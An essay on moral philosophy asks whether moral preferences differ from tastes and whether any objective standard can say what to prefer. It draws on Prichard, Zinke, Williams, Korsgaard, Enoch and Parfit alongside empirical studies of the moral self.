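In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), Prichard argues that showing someone that her duty is to her advantage doesn't answer whether she ought to do it, even if the same could be shown for everyone. He imagines someone who finds her duties irksome and asks why she should keep her engagements when she loses by it. If a philosopher proves that keeping them will make her happy, she will stop hesitating. But she wanted to know whether she ought to keep them, and the proof "only makes us want to keep them".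 Prichard even thought Kant was wrong to call hypothetical imperatives imperatives, since they don't tell anyone what she is obliged to do.

The gas chamber example shows what he meant. Suppose somebody convinces the engineer that he would sleep better and earn more designing bridges, and he changes jobs. That is a good result, but it doesn't settle whether designing gas chambers was wrong. It would have been just as wrong if he had slept very well.

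Gauthier has two replies. One is that his theory doesn't tell people to keep agreements for the sake of advantage. He argues that a person may expect to do better by adhering to morality even though doing better isn't her main aim when she chooses. The diver who services her partner's equipment on Friday does it because she agreed to. Advantage explains why she has a reason to be the sort of person who keeps agreements, but it doesn't change her sense of obligation.

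He can also ask what other answer Prichard would accept. If a woman asks why she should keep a promise, and the answer can't appeal to anything she cares about, it is hard to see what could satisfy her.

Prichard agreed that no answer could, and he thought this showed something was wrong with asking. In his view, we recognise an obligation directly, much as we see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. Reflection can help us understand the facts. For example, someone may not see what is wrong with telling a story until she realises that it will hurt a listener's feelings. But once she has the facts, she must recognise the obligation directly, and an argument from non-moral considerations can't replace that recognition.

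His criticism of the self-interested answer seems correct. Showing that a sense of duty benefits the person who has it doesn't show that she has the duty, just as the billionaire's prize doesn't show that the toxin is worth drinking. His own account is less satisfying. He thought people disagree about their obligations because some of them haven't thought enough, but each side of any disagreement can say that about the other. His explanation also doesn't address the knave, who can agree that he ought to be honest and still take the money.

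### Obligations to change what one wants

Prichard denied that we can have an obligation to act from a particular motive, which matters for anyone who thinks that morality can require a change of preferences. If a man pays his bills only because he is afraid of the county court, he has still done what he ought to do, though not in the way he should. Prichard argued that an obligation can concern only actions, and that a man can't produce a motive on the spot.

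Prichard thought that people have an obligation to overcome their timidity and greed, and that the obligation is theirs because nobody else can directly change their dispositions. A coward can't have a duty to act from courage this afternoon, but he can have a duty to do things that will make him braver by next year. Sceptics about the toxin puzzle draw the same distinction between wanting to drink the toxin and going to a hypnotist. So even on Prichard's strict view, a cruel man may have a duty to make himself kinder, whether or not it would get him anything he now wants.

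### Judging motives by their effects

The contrast between moral and instrumental evaluation is less sharp for a consequentialist, who judges things morally by their consequences. Prichard rejected this approach. He argued that if the badness of pain were the reason it is wrong to hurt other people, it would be an equally good reason against hurting oneself, which we call foolish rather than wrong. But many philosophers accept some form of consequentialism, and they can apply it to motives as well as acts.

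Utilitarians hold that the best act is the one that leads to the most happiness, or utility, overall. Robert Adams's 1976 paper *Motive Utilitarianism* considers the parallel view that the best motives for a person to have are those that lead to the most utility. His example is Jack, an art lover who becomes so absorbed in the cathedral at Chartres that he stays longer than he should, misses his dinner and has to drive in the dark. A man who cared only about maximizing utility would have left sooner, but he would have enjoyed the cathedral much less because he would have kept checking whether it was time to go. Jack's love of art may therefore be the best motive for him to have, even though it makes him do something that is not the best act.

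An adherent of this view evaluates a preference as a means, so in one sense her moral evaluation is instrumental. But she asks whether the preference promotes everybody's good, while an agent who evaluates it instrumentally asks whether it promotes what he himself wants. The contented murderer has no instrumental reason to take a pill that would make him gentle, but by Adams's standard he should take it, because fewer people would die. For Gandhi, the two standards happen to agree. If becoming vengeful would mean fewer deaths, he has an instrumental reason to become vengeful, and a utilitarian will approve if nothing else is at stake.

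Under Adams's standard, we judge a preference by the effects of having it, not by its object. Yet many would say that the vengeful desire to hurt people in Gandhi's case is bad even when having it prevents a war. They are judging the object of the desire. A moral judge can sensibly consider both, just as one can admit that it would be good for the demon's victim to want the saucer of mud and still think the mud is worthless. Someone who calls a preference morally bad may therefore mean that its object is bad or that having it has bad effects.

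### Changing what other people want

A moral standard can also be a reason to alter somebody else's preferences. This is a particular problem for preference utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that satisfies the most preferences. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that one can satisfy a person's preference by changing the world to fit what she wants or by changing what she wants to fit the world. If satisfaction is all that counts, the two are equally good, and persuading a starving man to want to die would be as good as giving him food.

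Nobody would choose the second, but Zinke thinks that changing people's preferences is sometimes right. In one of her examples, Ann is a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice. Singing lessons won't help, so her parents might encourage an interest in painting or sport, or introduce her to punk. In another, Ann is older and planning her honeymoon. She wants to go to the mountains and her fiancé wants to go to the sea, but they can afford only one trip and insist on taking it together. A friend who could get one of them to prefer the other's choice would do them both a favour.

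One might object that Ann also wants nobody to interfere with her ambitions. Zinke replies that a thorough meddler would change that preference first, so that changing her ambition wouldn't frustrate any preference she still has. The reply is logically sound, but it makes the approach look worse, because the approach lets the meddler remove a person's objections instead of respecting them.

Zinke describes a machine that deletes every preference the world doesn't satisfy and then makes people want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, they will want it to be even. Everybody connected to the machine therefore has every preference satisfied. A preference utilitarian who doesn't care how satisfaction comes about should conclude that we have a duty to connect ourselves and everyone else. Parfit had offered a milder case, in which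 someone injects you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, and promises you a lifetime's supply. You will then have an extra desire satisfied every day, but few people would welcome the injection.

Zinke suggests that we should satisfy the preferences people actually have and change them only if satisfying them is impossible. This rule fits most of these judgements, but she doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it. The natural justification is that people should shape their own preferences, which appeals to the value of autonomy, while preference utilitarianism is supposed to value only satisfaction.

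The rule also seems too permissive. Suppose a teacher under an oppressive regime has pupils who want to live freely, and neither she nor they can do anything about the regime. Their wish is as impossible to satisfy as Ann's, so by the rule she should teach them to be content. That would be wrong even if it made them satisfied, because their wish is reasonable and the regime is wrong to frustrate it, whereas nobody wrongs Ann by not buying her records.

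How a preference is changed also matters. Ann's parents could slip her a pill that would remove her ambition overnight, but painting lessons are preferable because they give her something to consider and leave her free to reject it. She may try painting for a month, find it dull and go back to singing. If all that mattered were whether she ended up with satisfied preferences, the pill would be better, since it is quicker and more certain to work.

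## What separates a moral preference from a taste

Freeman told Peterdjones that he saw his preference for strawberry ice cream over vanilla and his preference not to design better gas chambers as the same kind of preference, and asked what anyone gained by calling one of them moral. For comparison, he invented another distinction, in which a preference is "blort" if one can easily describe it without the letter "s". We could sort all of a person's preferences into blort and non-blort, but nobody would have any reason to care which was which.

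Freeman opposed gas chambers as much as Peterdjones did, and wanted other people to oppose them too. His complaint was about the word "moral." Learning and using a concept takes effort, so he thought people should keep this one only if it made their thinking clearer.

Peterdjones replied that one could also call everything a person thinks a belief and ignore the difference between true and false beliefs. Astronomy and astrology would then both be beliefs, but astrology would still be false. Likewise, if everything that drives a person is a preference, we can still ask which preferences she should have.

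He was right that Freeman's broad use of "preference" doesn't settle that question, but the comparison with beliefs doesn't settle it either. The comparison also doesn't show what the label "moral" is for.

### What the label is for

One difference, according to the philosopher David Enoch, is how we should settle disagreements. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Taking Morality Seriously* explains his argument with a case in which two people find a stray dog. One wants to look after it while they search for the owner, and the other wants to torture it. Friends who want to see different films can toss a coin or take turns, but it would be wrong to toss a coin over the dog. Enoch uses this difference to argue against views on which moral answers depend on our preferences. It also suggests that we can use the word "moral" to tell someone that a disagreement shouldn't be settled by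 compromise.

Freeman could make the same point in his own vocabulary by saying that his preference about ice cream concerns only what he eats, whereas his preference about gas chambers concerns what everybody does, so he has no reason to compromise with someone who wants to build one. This distinction is better than blort, but it doesn't quite match the moral one, because a man who wants all his neighbours to paint their houses white also has a preference about what other people do, and he needn't think that a blue house is wicked.

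Eugene suggested that thinking about a preference can change it, and that this happens more often with moral preferences than with tastes. Freeman rather liked the idea that moral preferences are the ones worth talking about, but he didn't want a preference to count as moral just because people are easily confused about it. Peterdjones gave him an example of an argument that changes a preference: "If you approve of womens rights, you should approve of Gay rights." Freeman couldn't see how such an argument could be valid.

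The argument could be valid if the listener supports women's rights because she thinks the law shouldn't treat people worse for characteristics that harm nobody. She then has to extend her support, give up the principle or find a relevant difference. Nobody can argue this way from liking chocolate to liking coffee. Freeman could answer that the listener's support for women's rights was a derived preference all along, and that the argument only showed her what her more basic preference implied. It is still useful to know which preferences rest on principles, since those are the ones an argument can affect.

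### A pill for pay

One of Freeman's opponents also proposed a test based on the murder pill. Would you take a pill that reversed the preference, perhaps for money? You probably would if it made you like vanilla better than chocolate, but probably not if it made you want people to be murdered.

A moral preference and a taste differ partly in how much they are worth to the person who has them. Suppose a man buys 50 ice creams a year and would pay up to 50 cents extra to have each one in chocolate. His preference is worth $25 a year to him, so he should accept $5,000 to take a pill that removes it. He actually loses even less than $25 a year by taking the pill, because he wants chocolate only as long as he enjoys it more, whereas Gandhi's wish for people not to be killed has no such condition. Offering someone money to take the pill therefore mixes up how much a preference matters to her with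 whether she wants its object even if she stops caring about it.

In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch uses a joke to distinguish moral preferences from tastes. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's disgusting. Enoch compares the child to someone who is glad she doesn't live in the Middle Ages, because she would have had false beliefs about the earth's orbit. Her remark isn't funny, because the orbit doesn't depend on what she believes. Enoch suggests testing any subject by seeing whether a version of the joke works. "I'm glad I don't like murder, because if I did I would kill people" doesn't work as a joke, which suggests that the wrongness of murder is more like a fact of astronomy than a dislike of spinach.

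However, the woman who wants trees planted can also say, without absurdity, that she is glad she wants them, because otherwise there would be fewer trees. Her wish needn't be moral, since she may just want a wood on that hill. The joke fails whenever someone wants a thing regardless of how she will later feel, as is the case with many hobbies and loyalties.

Looking at how much money a person would turn down doesn't help either. A fanatic who wants heretics burned may refuse any sum to take a pill that would make him tolerant. He is as firm as Gandhi, but he is wrong to want them burned. A lifelong supporter of a football club may refuse to be paid to support its rivals, though he doesn't think their supporters are doing anything wrong. And someone who thinks white lies are slightly wrong might give up that moral conviction for the price of a holiday.

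The offer of money may itself cause some refusals. *Putting a Price on Empathy* (Carter, 2015) discusses "taboo trade-offs", which weigh something like money against a value people hold sacred. Such offers tend to provoke outrage. Carter quotes the view that anyone willing to put a price on a friendship isn't a true friend. A widow might be insulted by an offer to buy her love for her late husband. This would show that she considers her love not for sale, but it wouldn't make that love a moral conviction.

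### Pills that people would refuse

In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) ran four studies on whether healthy young people would take drugs to enhance their social, emotional and cognitive traits. People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), participants rated reflexes and rote memory the least fundamental of 19 traits, and empathy and kindness the most. Carter reports that only 13% were willing to enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness, the lowest figures in the study.

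The refusals don't clearly support the pill test, because these pills would have made people kinder. Someone who refuses the murder pill because she wants other people to be safe and well has, if anything, a reason to take the kindness pill. The refusals fit better with a wish to remain oneself, and participants mentioned authenticity more than any other concern. Mood and self-confidence, which aren't especially moral, ranked just below empathy.

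Riis and colleagues also found that people's moral views about an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. The reluctance to enhance a fundamental trait disappeared when an advertising slogan presented the drug as enabling people to be themselves. The trait in that study was feeling comfortable with strangers, and Carter doubts that a slogan would reduce reluctance to enhance kindness as much.

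Some of the reluctance may be about pills. Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017) had 293 Americans read about a 13-year-old bully who is offered four weeks of empathy training, as either a daily pill or a daily video game. They concluded that people think the means matter morally, so a person could object to taking a pill to change a preference without objecting to having the new preference.

People may also think they are kind enough already, so *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* asked 800 people to rate themselves on various traits as well as say how much they wanted to change each one. It also asked 958 people who knew them well to rate them and say how much they wanted them to change. Both groups wanted less change in traits such as honesty, compassion and fairness than in traits such as anxiety and productiveness, even after the study accounted for participants' current ratings.

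Three further studies, with 252, 303 and 301 participants, looked for the reason. *People Prioritize Well-Being Over Morality in the Context of Self-Improvement* reports that people mainly want to improve the traits they expect to help them achieve their goals and be happier, and that they expect moral improvement to help less. People can name moral improvements when asked. In *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral*, 1,818 people each described a change that would make them more moral, and compassion came up most often. But when people choose for themselves, they seem to judge changes to themselves largely by usefulness. This is consistent with Freeman's view, though Peterdjones could reply that they may be choosing badly.

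### Becoming someone else

Peterdjones had his own explanation of why the two pills differ. He said that you would still be you if you suddenly started liking vanilla, but that liking murder would turn you into someone you now hate.

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, tested something close to this. In one of their five studies, 209 Americans imagined pills that each permanently removed a single trait, and rated how much the person would change, from 0% for "the same person as before" to 100% for "completely different now". Moral traits averaged 60.7%, other personality traits 51.8%, desires and preferences 40.4%, memories 39.2% and perception 37.7%. Some of the individual results were:

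| What the pill removes | Average rated change |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment of a favourite food | 28.4% |
| Enjoyment of rock music | 29.3% |
| Empathy for the suffering of others | 64.3% |
| Traumatic memories | 65.5% |
| Ability to recognise loved ones | 69.0% |
| Psychopathy | 73.6% |

The other studies gave similar results. For example, 148 people read about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. They rated how strongly they disagreed that he was still Jim, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.3 if his mind was unchanged, 3.7 if he had lost his memories, 3.7 if he had lost all his desires, and 4.8 if he had lost his moral conscience.

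So Peterdjones was right about how most people see the two pills. But psychopathy is at the bottom of the table because removing it changes a person even more than removing empathy does, and nobody would take that as a reason for a psychopath to stay as he is. A preference can be central to who someone is even if he ought to lose it. The ability to recognise one's family, which isn't a moral trait, also scored higher than empathy.

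Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that these studies confuse being the same person with being similar, a criticism that *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* tries to address. A man who comes back from war cruel may seem like a different person to his wife, but he still owes whatever he borrowed before he left. The objection is serious for a theory of personal identity, but it matters less to Peterdjones's argument, which requires only that he would become the sort of person he hates.

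People differ in where they draw the line between moral preferences and tastes. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits give morality less extra weight, or none, when they judge identity. They sort preferences more as Freeman did, while most people sort them as Peterdjones did. The fact that most people agree with Peterdjones doesn't show whose view of murder is better.

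### Facts, morals and tastes

Freeman suspected that "moral" might just mean "strongly held". Goodwin and Darley (2008) collected evidence on this in *The psychology of meta-ethics* by comparing how people treat moral claims, facts, social conventions and tastes. In their first experiment, 50 Princeton students said how much they agreed with statements and whether each was true, false or an opinion. The students then learned that someone else strongly disagreed, and said whether that person was surely mistaken or whether neither of them may be mistaken.

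A response scored 3 if the student thought there was a truth of the matter and that one side had to be mistaken, 1 if the student thought neither, and 2 if the student thought only one of these things. The second experiment, with 76 students, replaced the question about truth and opinion with whether there could be a correct answer. The average scores were:

| | Fact | Ethics | Convention | Taste |
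|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2.91 | 2.56 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| Second experiment | 2.70 | 2.60 | 1.97 | 1.43 |

The students treated moral claims almost like facts, and strength of feeling doesn't explain why. On a six-point scale, they agreed slightly more with the claim that Bill Clinton was a better speaker than George W. Bush (5.52) than with the claim that giving anonymously to charity is good (5.42). Yet only 12% called the claim about Clinton true, against 36% for the claim about charity. Students were more likely to treat a moral claim as objective if they agreed with it strongly, but they clearly didn't use "true" to mean "I feel strongly about this".

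They were also more willing to call some moral claims true than others. They tended to agree that it is permissible to help a dying friend in terrible pain to end his life, but only 8% called this true, compared with 61% for the claim that it is wrong to rob a bank to pay for a holiday. In *Aspects of Folk Morality*, Sarkissian concludes from such research that ordinary views about the status of morality are vaguer than most philosophers had assumed.

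Two later studies, reported in *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016), found the same order with other participants, who treated moral claims as almost as objective as physical facts and much more objective than tastes. Younger people did so less than older ones. These judgments also vary with personality. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes a study in which people more open to new experiences more often said that, when two characters disagree about whether an act is wrong, neither has to be mistaken.

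Beebe reports that in a 2012 follow-up, Goodwin and Darley found that people treat a moral claim as more objective when they think most others accept it. That may be sensible, since widespread agreement is sometimes evidence. But if a regime persuaded nearly everyone that its gas chambers were justified, its citizens would still be wrong, even though they would presumably see this claim as more objective.

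## Whether an objective standard could say what to prefer

People treat many moral claims almost as they treat facts, but they could all be wrong to do so. Eugene complained on LessWrong that he wanted an objective basis for deciding what to prefer. Here, a standard for preferences is objective if its correctness doesn't depend on what the person being judged actually prefers. Philosophers have proposed several standards, some much more independent of that person than others, and the contented murderer is a useful test of them. Suppose he has no false beliefs and his preferences are perfectly coherent. Anyone who thinks he shouldn't want to kill has to explain what mistake he is making.

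### Hume on final preferences

David Hume would have answered that the murderer, however repulsive, is making no mistake of reasoning. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he wrote that it isn't contrary to reason for a man to prefer the end of the world to a scratch on his finger, to accept total ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease, or to prefer what he knows is the lesser good for himself. So for Hume, reason supports selfishness no more than it supports kindness.

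As Parfit explains, Hume held this view because he thought reasoning dealt only with beliefs, which can be true or false. A desire can't be false, so reasoning can discredit it only by discrediting a belief it rests on. If the diver wants to visit a reef because she has heard it has turtles, she has a reason to lose interest when she learns it has none. But her desire to be underwater for its own sake doesn't rest on any such belief.

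Parfit objects that people reason about what to do as well as about what to believe. A desire might therefore be open to criticism without being false, if it gives its owner no reason to act on it. This is a gap in Hume's argument, but the objection doesn't identify any desires that can be criticized this way.

Parfit adds that a desire can deserve criticism and still affect what someone should do. A claustrophobic woman in a lift may want to get out even though she knows she is in no danger. Her desire is like a fear without the belief that would justify it, but she still has a reason to leave because she intensely dislikes being there.

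### Preferences that don't fit together

Someone who agrees with Hume can still find fault with a set of preferences. Suppose the diver prefers the reef to the wreck, the wreck to the cave, and the cave to the reef. Whichever dive she picks, she would rather do another. MacIntosh argues that until she puts her preferences in order, they give her no basis for choosing among the three dives, and nobody can say whether her choice served them. He doesn't think reason obliges her to put them in order.

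A common argument for consistency is that inconsistent preferences could cost her money. She starts with a wreck ticket and pays €1 to exchange it for a reef ticket, another €1 to exchange that for a cave ticket, and another €1 to exchange that for a wreck ticket. She now has the ticket she started with and €3 less. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Carlsmith asks why someone who denies that there is any objective moral truth should care about consistency, and doesn't find the money pump a fully adequate answer. It does seem limited, because the diver might notice what is happening after the first round and stop trading, and the loss counts against her preferences only because she also wants to keep her money.

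Carlsmith discusses three claims that many people find plausible: it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, it is all right to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and there is no morally important difference between the two cases. These can't all be true, so a person who believes in moral truth has to give one up, but a person who doesn't could accept the inconsistency and buy the suit. If she happens to dislike inconsistency, that is one preference among many, and she might like the suit more. Yet moral philosophers generally treat consistency as a fixed constraint and don't weigh it against other things.

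Consistency also doesn't determine which preference to reverse. The diver can become consistent by reversing any one of the three, and the murderer's preferences are already consistent.

MacIntosh's own test is stricter, because he also asks whether keeping a preference helps to satisfy it. But he allows a person's first preferences to be anything. He also considers the objection that his theory can't show any new preference to be rational, since the old preference that justified acquiring it is gone. He replies that the new preference can justify itself as long as having it makes its object more likely, a condition that the murderer's wish to kill can also meet.

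### What one would want with all the facts

A more demanding standard is what a person would want if she knew more. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton gave the example of a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If he knew all about his condition, he would want his ill self to want clear fluids, and Railton took this to show what is in his interest.

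Parfit calls a theory of this type deliberative. On this theory, a person has most reason to do what would best achieve the desires she would have if she knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and was free from distorting influences. The relevant facts are those that would change her desires if she knew them.

This standard can show that an actual preference is mistaken even if the person doesn't yet see the mistake. But it still depends on how she would respond to the facts. Vivid knowledge of a slaughterhouse might turn one man into a vegetarian while another still wants to eat meat. Similarly, the murderer may know exactly what his victims suffer and enjoy their suffering.

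Parfit imagines a man with a doomsday machine who, knowing the facts and thinking clearly, would still rather destroy the world than scratch his finger. The deliberative theory implies that he would be rational to switch it on. A defender could reply that nobody who was thinking clearly would have such a desire. If this is part of what she means by "thinking clearly", she has already decided which desires are irrational instead of using information to find out. If it is a prediction, it is hard to check. Parfit adds that even a correct prediction wouldn't be enough, because if some desires are irrational, a complete theory of rationality should include that fact instead of relying on clear-headed people never to have them.

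Another question is why informed desires should have more authority than uninformed ones. The diver wipes her gauge because a clean gauge shows more accurately how much air is left. *Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong discussion of such theories, quotes the observation that their defenders don't usually think of informed desires this way. They think the informed person's responses make something good, rather than merely revealing that it is. But if the informed person has nothing to get right, it isn't obvious why knowing more should put her in a better position. Railton's traveller makes the theory look sensible because he wants to feel better all along, and the facts about milk are relevant to that.

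Full information may not be possible. David Sobel argued in 1994 that one person couldn't know what every life open to her would be like from the inside, because some lives feel as they do partly because the person living them doesn't know about the others. For example, someone who has tried every other kind of life can't find out how a sheltered life feels to a person who has never left her village.

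### Whether rational agents would agree

Michael Smith tried to make the standard the same for everyone. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that an act is right for someone if all fully rational agents would want it done in her circumstances. A fully rational agent has true beliefs and has revised her final desires until they form a unified whole. People's tastes are part of their circumstances, so rational agents who dislike the sea can agree that someone who loves it should dive. If all of them would want the murderer not to kill, he is mistaken to kill, whatever he wants.

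In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) argues that Smith doesn't adequately justify two of his claims. The first is that statements about what people have reason to do can be true only if fully rational agents would converge on the same desires. The second is that we can have some confidence that they would.

Smith based his hope largely on the fact that moral argument often brings people to agree, and he thought poor reasoning could explain many of the remaining disagreements. This has some force, but people who argue about morality usually have a lot in common to begin with, so their agreement is weak evidence about minds that don't share it.

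Making desires more unified doesn't guarantee agreement either. Suppose the murderer is tender towards his dog. He could make his desires more unified by extending this tenderness to people or by ceasing to care about the dog. Given everything else he wants, the second might be the smaller change.

Sobel's other target matters because, on Smith's view, if rational agents didn't agree, nobody would have a reason to do anything. The diver would have no reason to check her air. It is much easier to believe that reasons can differ from one agent to another. Thirty years after his book, Smith was still asking, in *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), whether reason can criticise what people want for its own sake.

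### Williams's condition

Bernard Williams thought that reasons had to depend on the individual. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) contrasts him with Kant, who held that knowing an act is right gives a person a reason to do it, whatever she wants. Williams called such reasons external and doubted that any existed. He accepted only internal reasons, which connect with something the agent already cares about.

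Williams's argument starts from the idea that if a man has a reason to do something, he must be able to do it for that reason. The reason would then help explain his act, which it could do only by motivating him. If it doesn't motivate him now, sound deliberation must be able to bring him to that motive. But Williams thought that deliberation has to start from motives the man already has. If none of them leads towards the act, only something other than reasoning could change him, such as a conversion or a head injury.

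Williams took a broad view of a person's motives. His list, quoted in Walden's *Practical Reason Not as Such* (2018), includes loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to value things. He also allowed that imagination can change what a person wants. A man who sees no point in visiting his aunt in hospital may picture her afternoon and find that he wants to go. So people can have reasons they don't yet recognise, and some of their preferences won't survive deliberation.

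But under this condition, anyone whose motives are bad enough has no reason to behave better. Williams discussed a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't mind. He said we can call the man selfish or brutal, but if nothing in him responds to her unhappiness, he has no reason to be nicer. Foot had reached much the same conclusion in 1972 about villains.

Christine Korsgaard pointed out in 1986 that Williams's argument proves less than it seems to. If he is right, a reason must be able to move a person insofar as she is rational, but he doesn't show what can move a rational person. If simply being an agent commits her to certain concerns, everyone who deliberates already has a starting point from which to reach them. His condition would then be compatible with requirements that apply to everybody, including the murderer.

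### Requirements of agency itself

Korsgaard tried to find such a commitment. Walden classes her as a constructivist, someone who thinks that things have value because their value follows from the standpoint of creatures who already value something. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argued roughly as follows:

1. People can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them, so they need reasons.
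2. They find reasons in how they think of themselves, for example as a mother or a diver.
3. They could give up any one of these roles, but without any role they would have no reason to do anything.
4. They need a role because they are human, reflective creatures, so in treating any role as a source of reasons, they treat their own humanity as valuable.
5. They must therefore value humanity in other people too.

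If this argument works, the murderer is incoherent after all, because he relies on the value of humanity whenever he acts for a reason, yet he destroys humanity in someone else.

The last step is difficult because the murderer can admit that his own humanity matters to him and deny that this commits him to caring about anyone else's. Korsgaard answers that reasons are essentially shareable, much like the meanings of words. When a stranger shouts "Stop, you're hurting me", we hear a reason and not just a noise. That is true of most people, but the murderer may hear a reason to carry on, since understanding what the stranger wants doesn't require him to want it too.

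Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, raised a more general objection, which applies to any theory that, like Korsgaard's, says every agent must have certain aims. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks those aims. If the shmagent is told that he must value humanity to count as an agent, he says he is happy not to count as one. Similarly, anyone who plays chess has to try to checkmate her opponent, but someone who enjoys moving the pieces can decline to play chess. She needs a further reason to play, and Enoch thinks the shmagent needs a further reason to be an agent.

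Defenders often reply that agency, unlike chess, isn't optional. If someone asks whether he has a reason to be an agent, he is already deliberating, which only agents do, and it would be self-defeating for him to use deliberation to escape agency. Leffler (2019), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, accepts that this reply works against an agent who is considering becoming a shmagent, but argues that it fails against a shmagent who was never an agent and wonders whether to become one.

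*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This seems possible. The diver has a reason to care about her air supply because she needs to breathe, and she doesn't first need a reason to be a creature that breathes. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides have misunderstood where the norms of agency get their authority, and so have overestimated Enoch's objection.

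However, these replies don't establish how much agency requires. Korsgaard needs a single notion of agency that the murderer can't escape and that also rules out murder. If agency only requires having aims and acting on them, it is hard to escape, but it doesn't rule out murder, because the murderer does both. If it also requires valuing other people, he may not be an agent in that sense, and he can keep acting as he does without being one.

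Walden thinks that constructivists have overlooked features that lie between those every agent must have and what a particular agent happens to value. He imagines Igor, who waits in a museum queue because he has absorbed a social norm, not because he has worked out that it's the best way to get in. The norm shapes which options occur to him, much as the grammar of his language shapes his sentences, so he never considers walking past the queue. Walden argues that features like this could help determine what people have reason to do. Reasons would then depend less on individual wants, but a preference can fit a community's norms and still be terrible. Igor's community also has a code of honour, so he responds to an insult with a challenge to a duel. Under the Nazis, many people's terrible preferences fit the norms of their community.

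### Reasons that depend on nobody's wants

Realists about reasons think that some things are worth wanting whether or not anyone wants them. In MacIntosh's account of Nagel's view, reasons form a standard of goodness that is the same for everyone at all times, and an act is rational only if it aims at something good by that standard. A person's desires matter only by affecting what is good. For example, it may be good for the diver to have her dive if she wants it. MacIntosh adds that Nagel doesn't claim to know exactly what the standard contains.

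Parfit supports realism by looking at the reasons people give. Someone who helps an injured stranger would normally say that the stranger needed help, not that she wanted to help. Likewise, a person reads a book because it is witty. Parfit recognises that this doesn't refute the opposing view, because a reason can depend on a desire without itself being a desire. For example, a book's account of the causes of the First World War is a reason to read it only for someone who wants to know about them. The dispute is over whether the stranger's need is also a reason to help only for someone with a relevant desire.

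On a realist view, the victims' suffering is a reason for the murderer not to kill them. If he thinks otherwise, he has a false belief about reasons, even if all his other beliefs are true and his preferences are consistent.

Many philosophers find objective truths about what we have reason to prefer mysterious. Mintz-Woo (2017), in *On Parfit's Ontology*, explains that Parfit thinks claims about reasons can be true without describing special objects, whether in the ordinary world or in a timeless realm where numbers might exist. Enoch, who is also a realist, argues that we can't do without these truths when we deliberate. A woman agonising over whether to report her brother to the police is trying to find the right answer rather than choosing at random, so she has to assume that there is one. But she may also be trying to find out what she cares about most, and the right answer could depend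 on that.

Parfit also argued that if there are no objective truths about what we have reason to want, then nothing matters. *Nietzsche and the hope of normative convergence* appears in *Does Anything Really Matter?*, a collection of replies to this claim. One natural reply is that things can matter to people without mattering in Parfit's sense. The father who insured his life would still care about his children if he gave up realism. Parfit would answer that this is only a fact about the father, and that his own question was whether the children were worth caring about.

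Realism makes Freeman's question about testing preferences especially hard to answer. The diver can check her gauge because the air in the tank affects the needle, but truths about reasons don't seem to affect anything. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution has shaped what people value by favouring whatever helped their ancestors to have children. If truths about reasons are independent of that process, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to match them. Realists can reply that some truths are obvious to anyone who thinks about them, such as that agony is bad. They need at least one example in which this reply is more convincing than Hume's view.

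### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares greatly about the quality of his experiences, and equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday, though he knows that the agony will hurt as much as on any other day, that he will be the one to suffer it, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds his pain like anybody else.

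The man in Parfit's example already has all the information, so learning more wouldn't change his preferences. Parfit still thinks the man's pattern of concern is irrational. The fact that a pain will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it, so the man prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.

Parfit accepts some odd or unexplained desires. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and neither group is irrational. Nagel imagined someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon just because he likes the idea, and Parfit calls this an excellent whim. It can even be rational to choose the worse of two pains, for example as a penance or to toughen oneself. The Tuesday man has no such purpose. He thinks pain is worth avoiding, but ignores some future pain because it will fall on a Tuesday.

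To show that this fault isn't confined to absurd cases, Parfit imagines a man who cares fully about the next 12 months and half as much about everything later. Offered two weeks of pain in 11 months or three weeks in 13 months, he counts the first as 2 and the second as

3 × 0.5 = 1.5,

so he chooses the extra week. Many people care less about pain the further away it is, and Parfit thinks that this may be defensible. But it is hard to believe that a pain becomes half as important between week 52 and week 53.

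*Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) tries to reach the same verdict by appealing to coherence. It argues that indifference to Tuesdays is ad hoc and treats like cases differently, so a more coherent set of desires wouldn't include it. But this requires a stronger kind of coherence than the one that ruled out the diver's circular preferences, because the Tuesday man's preferences could be consistent. Carlsmith's question applies here too. A scientist prefers a smooth curve through the data because it is more likely to be true. If there is no truth about what to want, it is unclear why the Tuesday man should make his desires more uniform.

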